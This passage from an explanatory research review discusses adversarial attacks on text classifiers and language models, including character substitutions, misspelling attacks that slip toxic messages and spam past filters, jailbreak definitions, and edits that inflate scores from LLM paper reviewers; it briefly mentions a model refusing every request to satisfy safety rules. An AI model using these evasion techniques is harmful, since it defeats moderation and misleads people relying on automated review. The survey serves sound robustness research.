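Six people with native or near-native English then tried to write down the original sentences. Even when the program replaced 80% of the characters, they recovered at least 93% of all characters on average, whichever source it used. Accents made little difference, and the readers reproduced 75% of the accented sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones. They did get slightly more characters wrong in the accented sentences. Eger and colleagues think this may be because the accented set happened to contain more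 quotation marks, which often cause copying mistakes.

Pixel-based replacements were the hardest to undo, partly because they can turn one letter into another, such as "h" into "b". As with handwritten digits, a small change in pixels can change which character a reader sees. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) also reports that matching by pixel distance can miss similar characters that differ in size or position, and that many of the neighbours it produces for "Q" are difficult for people to recognise.

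The models coped much worse than the readers. In the tests with replacements chosen by official name, the losses relative to unaltered text were:

- *Pronunciation* (turning spelling into sounds): about 40% when the program replaced 10% of the characters.
- *Parts of speech*: more than 40% for all three programs tested, when it replaced 40%.
- *Toxic comments*: about 30%, and only when it replaced 90%.

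The largest loss on any task was 82%. The toxic-comment detector seems more robust partly because guessing scores 50% on its metric, so its score had less room to drop. Accents harmed the models almost exactly as much as the more varied replacements did, although readers found the accented text much easier to read. The harm to such a model evidently depends on whether it can recognize the character, and a close resemblance to the original helps no more than a faint one.

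These results do not show that the edits are imperceptible. The readers knew that the sentences had been altered and had to repair them, and anyone would notice a sentence in which most letters carry accents. As with misspelt words, people can recover the content and still see that something is wrong. The comparison with the models is also loose, because the readers copied out sentences while the models labelled them.

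Eger and colleagues found that replacing each unusual character with its nearest standard one almost fully restored performance on text with added accents, but slightly worsened results on clean text, some of which contains foreign words. For the more varied replacements, they generally got better results by training on altered text and giving the model information about how characters look. Neither method fully restored performance on the most heavily altered text.

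### One text, several token splits

A model's input can change even when the display and the stored characters stay the same, because a string can usually be split into tokens in several ways. If a vocabulary contains every piece of "cat", the word has four splits: "cat", "c" + "at", "ca" + "t" and "c" + "a" + "t". The number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. The tokenizer always produces the same split for a given string, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) notes that language models treat this standard split as equivalent to the text.

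Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, state what a model ought to do. Let T(x) be the set of all token sequences that spell out the string x. Then for any two sequences t₁ and t₂ in T(x), a model f should satisfy

f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂).

Models keep most of their performance in English when the same text is split into tokens differently. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks. With randomly split text, the models kept 93.4%, 87.7% and 73.1% of their usual performance. With every character as a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. An unusual split can even help. One model's accuracy on addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of long numbers from the right, as people do with thousands.

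Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in a test of 27 languages. With random splits, Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% of its usual performance on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8%. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 12.3% in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, though the two studies used different benchmarks. Losses were greater in languages that the standard split already breaks into many small tokens.

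It is doubtful whether a new split into tokens counts as a perturbation of the text, because the wording and every stored character code stay the same and the edit distance is zero. An attacker would have to supply the tokens directly, since chatbot software splits typed messages in the standard way. Unusual splits can also arise without an attacker, when developers change a model's vocabulary after training.

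Whether such an edit changes the input depends on where the input begins. The system as a whole receives the same string, but the neural network inside it receives a different list of tokens. It seems clearer to call this a perturbation of the network's input than of the text. Any loss of accuracy is still a fault, since the question and its correct answer are unchanged.

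## Real attackers and language models: when a change must go unnoticed

The previous section's strict definition, an edit that leaves the display unchanged, is stricter than most attackers need. Whether a change has to be imperceptible depends on what the attacker wants. A spammer does not care whether the recipient spots a misspelling, as long as the message gets past the filter and the recipient understands the offer. With general-purpose language models, there may not even be an original text to compare with.

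### How much freedom an attacker has

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which restrictions real attackers face. One of the team was Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce the fast gradient sign method. They define an adversarial example more broadly than most researchers do, as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, whether or not it began as something else. They then divide attackers into five classes by what they are free to submit:

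- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives a randomly chosen input and must alter it so that no person can tell the two versions apart.
- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, but must keep its content. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input.
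- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may submit anything that carries a required kind of content, such as an advertisement or a working malicious program.
- *Unconstrained input.* The attacker may submit anything at all.

Only the first two classes involve an original. In the other three, the attacker can write the text from scratch, so no limit on d(x, x′) describes what they may do. For example, one spammer may need to get a particular message past the filter, while another will settle for any message that sells the product. The second spammer can discard a blocked message and write a new one, so a limit on the number of edits would not restrict them.

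Gilmer and colleagues looked for real systems that fit each class. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a program that looks for copyrighted video, but can visibly crop the picture because viewers will tolerate it. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera. They found no compelling example of the first class. A subtle change may help an attacker because it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who can't find a subtle change can make a more obvious one or start from a different input.

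Most of the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed nevertheless used a random starting image and an Lp bound. A common justification was that an attacker might alter a stop sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow down in the wind.

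The argument rests on a 2018 search that found no examples, and Gilmer and colleagues call their own scenarios sketches. A later case might still turn up. For text, the nearest candidate is probably someone who tampers with a document whose owner has kept a copy. But an owner who compares the two files by computer would find even an edit that changes only hidden character codes and leaves the displayed text the same.

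### The case for dropping the requirement

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, made a similar case for text. They distinguish four uses of adversarial examples: exposing security problems, testing how a model copes with unusual input, explaining its decisions, and producing extra training data. Keeping changes small matters for training data, which should be of good quality. But a person sending an abusive message past a moderation system wants only to get it through and have the recipient understand it. Chen and colleagues conclude that this person does not need to hide the edits, however many there are.

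They therefore treat fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and sending few queries as the attacker's main goals, and keeping the edit distance small and the text fluent and grammatical as secondary ones. They also assume that, as is usual outside a laboratory, the attacker sees only whether the system accepts or rejects a message, not how confident the model is.

One of their examples is a vulgar joke about a toaster. The synonym attack PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and made the joke unintelligible. Their own method, which imitates a real attacker, breaks up the swear word and leaves the rest of the joke unchanged.

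To test attacks under these conditions, Chen and colleagues assembled Advbench, a collection of ten datasets of unreliable news, fake reviews, toxic messages, spam and confidential information. They also wrote ROCKET, a simple attack that misspells words and adds unrelated ones. Its rules come partly from messages that real users had written to evade detection. They ran ROCKET and five earlier attacks, one at two strengths, against BERT. They then had people rate how well the altered texts preserved the harmful meaning, with a maximum score of 2.

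| Attack | Success, offensive tweets | Average queries, offensive tweets | Meaning preserved, toxic messages (up to 2) | Success, Enron spam emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78.5 | 0.87 | 0.1% |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107.2 | 0.94 | 0.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139.1 | 0.35 | 1.4% |
| PSO | 66.9% | 233.1 | 0.69 | 1.0% |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings), weaker | 56.4% | 21.4 | 1.45 | 0.0% |
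| DeepWordBug, stronger | 85.4% | 21.7 | 1.03 | 0.0% |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 18.5 | 1.98 | 6.5% |

BERT-Attack fooled the model on more than half of the tweets, but its texts scored only 0.35 for preserving meaning. An attacker who used it would often get a message past the filter only to find that the intended meaning had been lost. In this setting, the attacker needs to preserve meaning for practical reasons, while researchers also require it to keep the test fair.

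ROCKET needed fewer queries than the other attacks and, for toxic messages, preserved meaning better. But it had the highest success rate on four of the ten datasets, while BERT-Attack had the highest on five, so the results don't fully support Chen and colleagues' description of ROCKET as superior overall. All the results come from a single model.

Spam is the standard example of an attack that need not be hidden, yet the attacks did worst on it, and none succeeded on more than 6.5% of the emails in either spam collection. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of confidence scores and the distinctive features of such texts, since BERT classified more than 99% of the unaltered emails correctly. The design of the test may be another reason. Chen and colleagues dropped the limit on the size of the change, but their attacks still had to alter a given email, whereas most spammers can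 write a new one.

Fake reviews raise a different problem, because in one of the datasets the label records whether a computer program wrote the review. An attacker's edits cannot change where the review came from, so every altered version keeps its correct label, even if it is gibberish. But the attacker needs the review to persuade a buyer, so checking the label doesn't show whether the attack would work.

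### Readers who must not grow suspicious

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues hold that a practical attack must make changes that people do not perceive, keep the grammar correct and preserve the meaning. Chen and colleagues do acknowledge that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent and look natural, and they put quality second only when it conflicts with the other goals.

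That order seems wrong for some attacks, though. A phishing message imitates a bank or an employer to obtain a password, so its reader has to believe it. If odd wording makes the reader suspicious, the attack fails even if the filter accepts the message and the reader understands every word. Readers also have to believe a fake review, but those in Dyrmishi and colleagues' 2023 study judged about 60% of altered reviews to be computer-altered.

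This reply shows that some attackers must avoid suspicion, but not that their changes must be imperceptible. The person who receives a phishing email never sees an earlier draft, so the sender can change every word as long as the result looks like a message from the bank. Some audiences also have no reason to object. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the people watching a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side, while a guard checking faces at an entrance is an opponent the attacker must also deceive.

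The table applies these distinctions to three attacks and to an ordinary test of a model's understanding.

| Scenario | Imperceptible beside an original? | Same meaning as a particular original? | Free of suspicion? | Correct label unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam that advertises a product | No | No, any text that makes the offer will do | Helpful but not essential | Yes, it is still spam |
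| Fake review or phishing message | No | No, any convincing text will do | Yes | Yes, it is still fake |
| Illegal copy of an article | No | Yes | No, readers know what they are getting | Yes, it is still a copy |
| Test of whether a classifier understands rewording | No | Only if the label depends on the full meaning | No | Yes |

None of the four scenarios requires imperceptibility, but all require the correct label to stay the same. The other two criteria depend on the scenario, so a researcher who reports an attack success rate "under realistic constraints" still has to specify the attacker.

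### Whether training on unrealistic attacks helps

Unrealistic attacks could still be useful if training on them protected a model against realistic ones. Unrealistic attacks are usually much faster to run, which matters because training needs many altered examples. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether such training works for text, network traffic and malicious software.

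For text, they call an attack realistic if it is meant to satisfy Morris and colleagues' four constraints. Synonym attacks such as TextFooler and PWWS meet that standard, but DeepWordBug does not, because it misspells words, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". When they ran the successful examples through LanguageTool's spelling correction, it eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's but only 7.31% of TextFooler's.

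They then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one pass on ordinary text and four passes on altered text. The table shows its accuracy under the PWWS attack. Neither set of altered texts came from PWWS, so every version of the model was tested against an attack it had not been trained on.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug's texts | Trained on TextFooler's texts |
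|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG-News | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings gave between a third and somewhat more than half of the improvement that training on synonyms gave. More misspellings did not close the gap, even with 20 training passes instead of 5. To explain this, the researchers compared the vectors that the model computes for the altered texts. The two attacks moved the vectors in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but TextFooler's synonym examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's misspellings, by 71.7% for positive film reviews. Training on misspellings would thus cover only part of the region that synonyms reach.

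The other two fields gave opposite results. For network traffic, training on examples that no real network could produce raised accuracy under a realistic attack to 100% on all three datasets, including one where it had been 0%. For malware, the same kind of training raised it only from 76.25% to 76.83%, while training on realistic examples raised it to 95.24%. But each realistic malware example took about 45 seconds to generate, compared with 0.002 seconds for an unrealistic one.

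The text result depends on which attacks count as realistic. Chen and colleagues say that real attackers mostly misspell words and rarely use synonym attacks, which need outside word lists and many queries. If they are right, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how well training on realistic attacks protects against unrealistic ones. The operator of a moderation system would need to know whether training on synonym attacks protects against misspellings, which Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test. The two groups disagree because Dyrmishi and colleagues call an attack realistic if its text could pass for natural, while Chen and colleagues call it realistic if someone would actually produce that text.

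### Rules that hold for every input

The models discussed so far have a fixed task, such as labelling a message as spam. A general-purpose language model answers almost any request, and its developers want it to follow rules such as never giving harmful information. An input that gets a model to break such a rule is called a jailbreak. Rando and colleagues argue that with rules like this, there is no reason to limit the size of a change.

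Their argument starts from why image researchers needed a limit. An attacker who can change a picture without restriction could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The model would then answer "dog", but this would be correct and of no interest. The right answer depends on the input, so the attacker has to keep the input close to one whose right answer is known. A robust image classifier satisfies

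f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label of x. Now let H be the set of harmful outputs. A language model that never produces one satisfies

f(x′) is not in H, for every text x′.

The second condition has no original x and no ε. A harmful answer breaks the rule whether the request resembles an ordinary question or is unlike anything written before. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of attacker unconstrained. Even a perfect measure of text similarity would not help define a successful attack.

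Without the limit, two studies of jailbreaks may allow quite different sets of inputs, which makes their results hard to compare. Some attackers also retrain the model itself, which no distance between texts can measure. Rando and colleagues add that the unlimited set contains trivial cases. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks for a copy, a model that repeats it has produced harmful output, but this reveals no meaningful new weakness. Like the cat replaced by a dog, such requests meet the formal condition without testing what the researcher cares about.

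The hard part of the definition also moves from the input to the output. H has no formal description, so researchers usually ask another language model to decide which answers belong to it. Rando and colleagues object that these models judge less well than humans, can be attacked, and may be biased towards defences that filter outputs in a similar way. The judge's errors change the success rate, as errors in similarity scores do for synonym attacks.

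The claim that such rules do not depend on the input is a simplification. Whether an answer does harm can depend on who asks and why, and Rando and colleagues themselves say that safety properties depend on context. They also note that a model could satisfy the rule by refusing every request, so any evaluation must check that it remains useful. Usefulness depends on the input, because an answer that helps with one question can be useless for another, so the argument holds for the prohibition but not for everything else developers want from the model.

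Small-change tests are still useful. Rando and colleagues describe the image bound as necessary but never sufficient for robustness. A classifier that fails when an attacker can make only tiny changes will also fail when the attacker has more freedom, but one that passes may still be insecure.

### Narrower objectives

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They say that limits on a change have served two purposes. Some reflect real restrictions on an attacker, such as having to keep pixel values within the valid range or escape detection. Others keep a test informative, because an attacker with no limits can usually defeat any defence. They compare earlier research with research on language models, describing the earlier limits as "tractable but incomplete"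 and listing "no constraints" for language models.

They define the robustness of a model f at an input x by the largest change in its output:

the maximum, over all x̃ in C(x), of the difference between f(x) and f(x̃),

where C(x) is the perturbation set. For a classifier, the difference is simple, since two labels are either the same or not. A language model returns whole passages, and Schwinn and colleagues point out that neither an Lp norm nor edit distance captures what a passage means. So a researcher who applies the definition to a language model needs a measure of similarity twice, once for the inputs and once for the outputs.

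The lack of limits also removes a useful check on experiments. For images, researchers could let the attacker change the whole picture, which should defeat any defence. If a defence survived, the evaluation was flawed. With language models, automatic attacks often fail even without limits, and people do better only with considerable effort, so a failed attack may show only that the search was weak.

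Schwinn and colleagues recommend splitting the problem into measurable parts. A benchmark might test one type of harm at a time instead of combining copyright, fairness and toxicity in a single score. In their example, a model's developers never tried to stop it from reproducing published text. The model may copy a passage for an ordinary user without any attack, but a combined benchmark would count the copying as a lack of robustness. They also ask for shared leaderboards and open models so that other researchers can repeat the tests.

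A narrower objective makes it clearer which outputs belong to H, but the attacker can still submit any text, and there is still no original to compare it with. A limit on the size of a change becomes useful again only if the correct output depends on a particular input.

### Where an original survives

Language models still do many tasks in which the correct output depends on the input. Rewording a question without changing what it asks should not change the answer, and changing a few words in a long document should barely change an assessment of it. *Breaking the Reviewer* tests the second case with scientific papers. Conferences receive more papers than their reviewers can handle, so some reviewers may use language models to help.

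Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1) scored 523 conference papers from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity, for a maximum total of 80 points. The researchers then altered passages of each paper to raise its total. They used two attacks that change characters, two that change words, and one that rewrites whole sentences in the style of the Bible. An attack counted as successful if the total rose by at least 1 point. Success rates ranged from 71% to 92%, and average increases ranged from 2.4 to 4.7 points.

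The researchers tried to show that the changes were small by comparing the altered sentences with the originals on modification rate (changed characters relative to length) and BERTScore. They also asked 31 students with a background in the field to pick the altered paper from a pair. In a second task, the students saw one altered paper, learned which attack had produced it, and looked for the altered paragraph.

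| Attack | Modification rate | BERTScore | Picked the altered paper | Found the altered paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (letters) | 0.9% | 0.982 | 62% | 96% |
| PuncAttack (punctuation) | 0.7% | 0.975 | 88% | 69% |
| TextFooler (words) | 7.6% | 0.989 | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack (words) | 13.6% | 0.983 | 50% | 8% |
| StyleAdv (sentences) | 131.2% | 0.856 | 73% | 21% |

The percentages for picking the altered paper seem to leave out students who said they could not tell. For BERT-Attack, 72% of students said this, and the rest picked correctly half the time, which is no better than guessing.

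The two similarity measures disagree. TextFooler changed about eight times as much of each sentence as DeepWordBug did, but its sentences were slightly closer to the originals by BERTScore. The researchers take the score of 0.856 for the Bible-style sentences as a sign of reasonable agreement in meaning. But in the same study, human reviews of *different* papers have an average BERTScore of 0.847 when compared with each other. Reviews share many stock phrases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a score in the mid-0.80s is weak evidence that two texts mean the same thing.

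Scores above 0.98 don't guarantee that the meaning is preserved either. In the example given for BERT-Attack, the edit reverses the meaning of a sentence by changing "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". Students were also least able to find BERT-Attack's edits. For images, a change too small to see was supposed to leave the content unchanged. In a long paper, readers can overlook a word that reverses a technical claim, even though they would notice it at once if they saw the two sentences side by side. The misspellings, by contrast, do not change what the paper says, yet 96% of the students' answers located them.

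The success rates also need caution because some of the rise in scores could come from picking the luckiest of many. The researchers ran the models at a setting that lets the output vary between runs, and the attacks queried the model about 25 to 70 times per paper on average, looking for the highest score. The researchers compare that score with the unaltered paper's score, not with the best of as many repeated scores for the unaltered paper. Their statistical test shows that the rise is not zero, but it does not separate the effect of the edits from the effect of the selection. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones.

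A dishonest author would face fewer restrictions than these attacks do. The author can revise any sentence before submitting the paper, and no reviewer has an unaltered version to compare it with. The author needs a paper that raises no suspicion, which puts this attack in the third of Gilmer and colleagues' classes. The researcher does need the original, because its score is used as the correct answer for the altered paper. That works for a misspelling or a stray punctuation mark, but less well for rewritten sentences, because one of the eight scores is for clarity and a clearer paper deserves a higher one.
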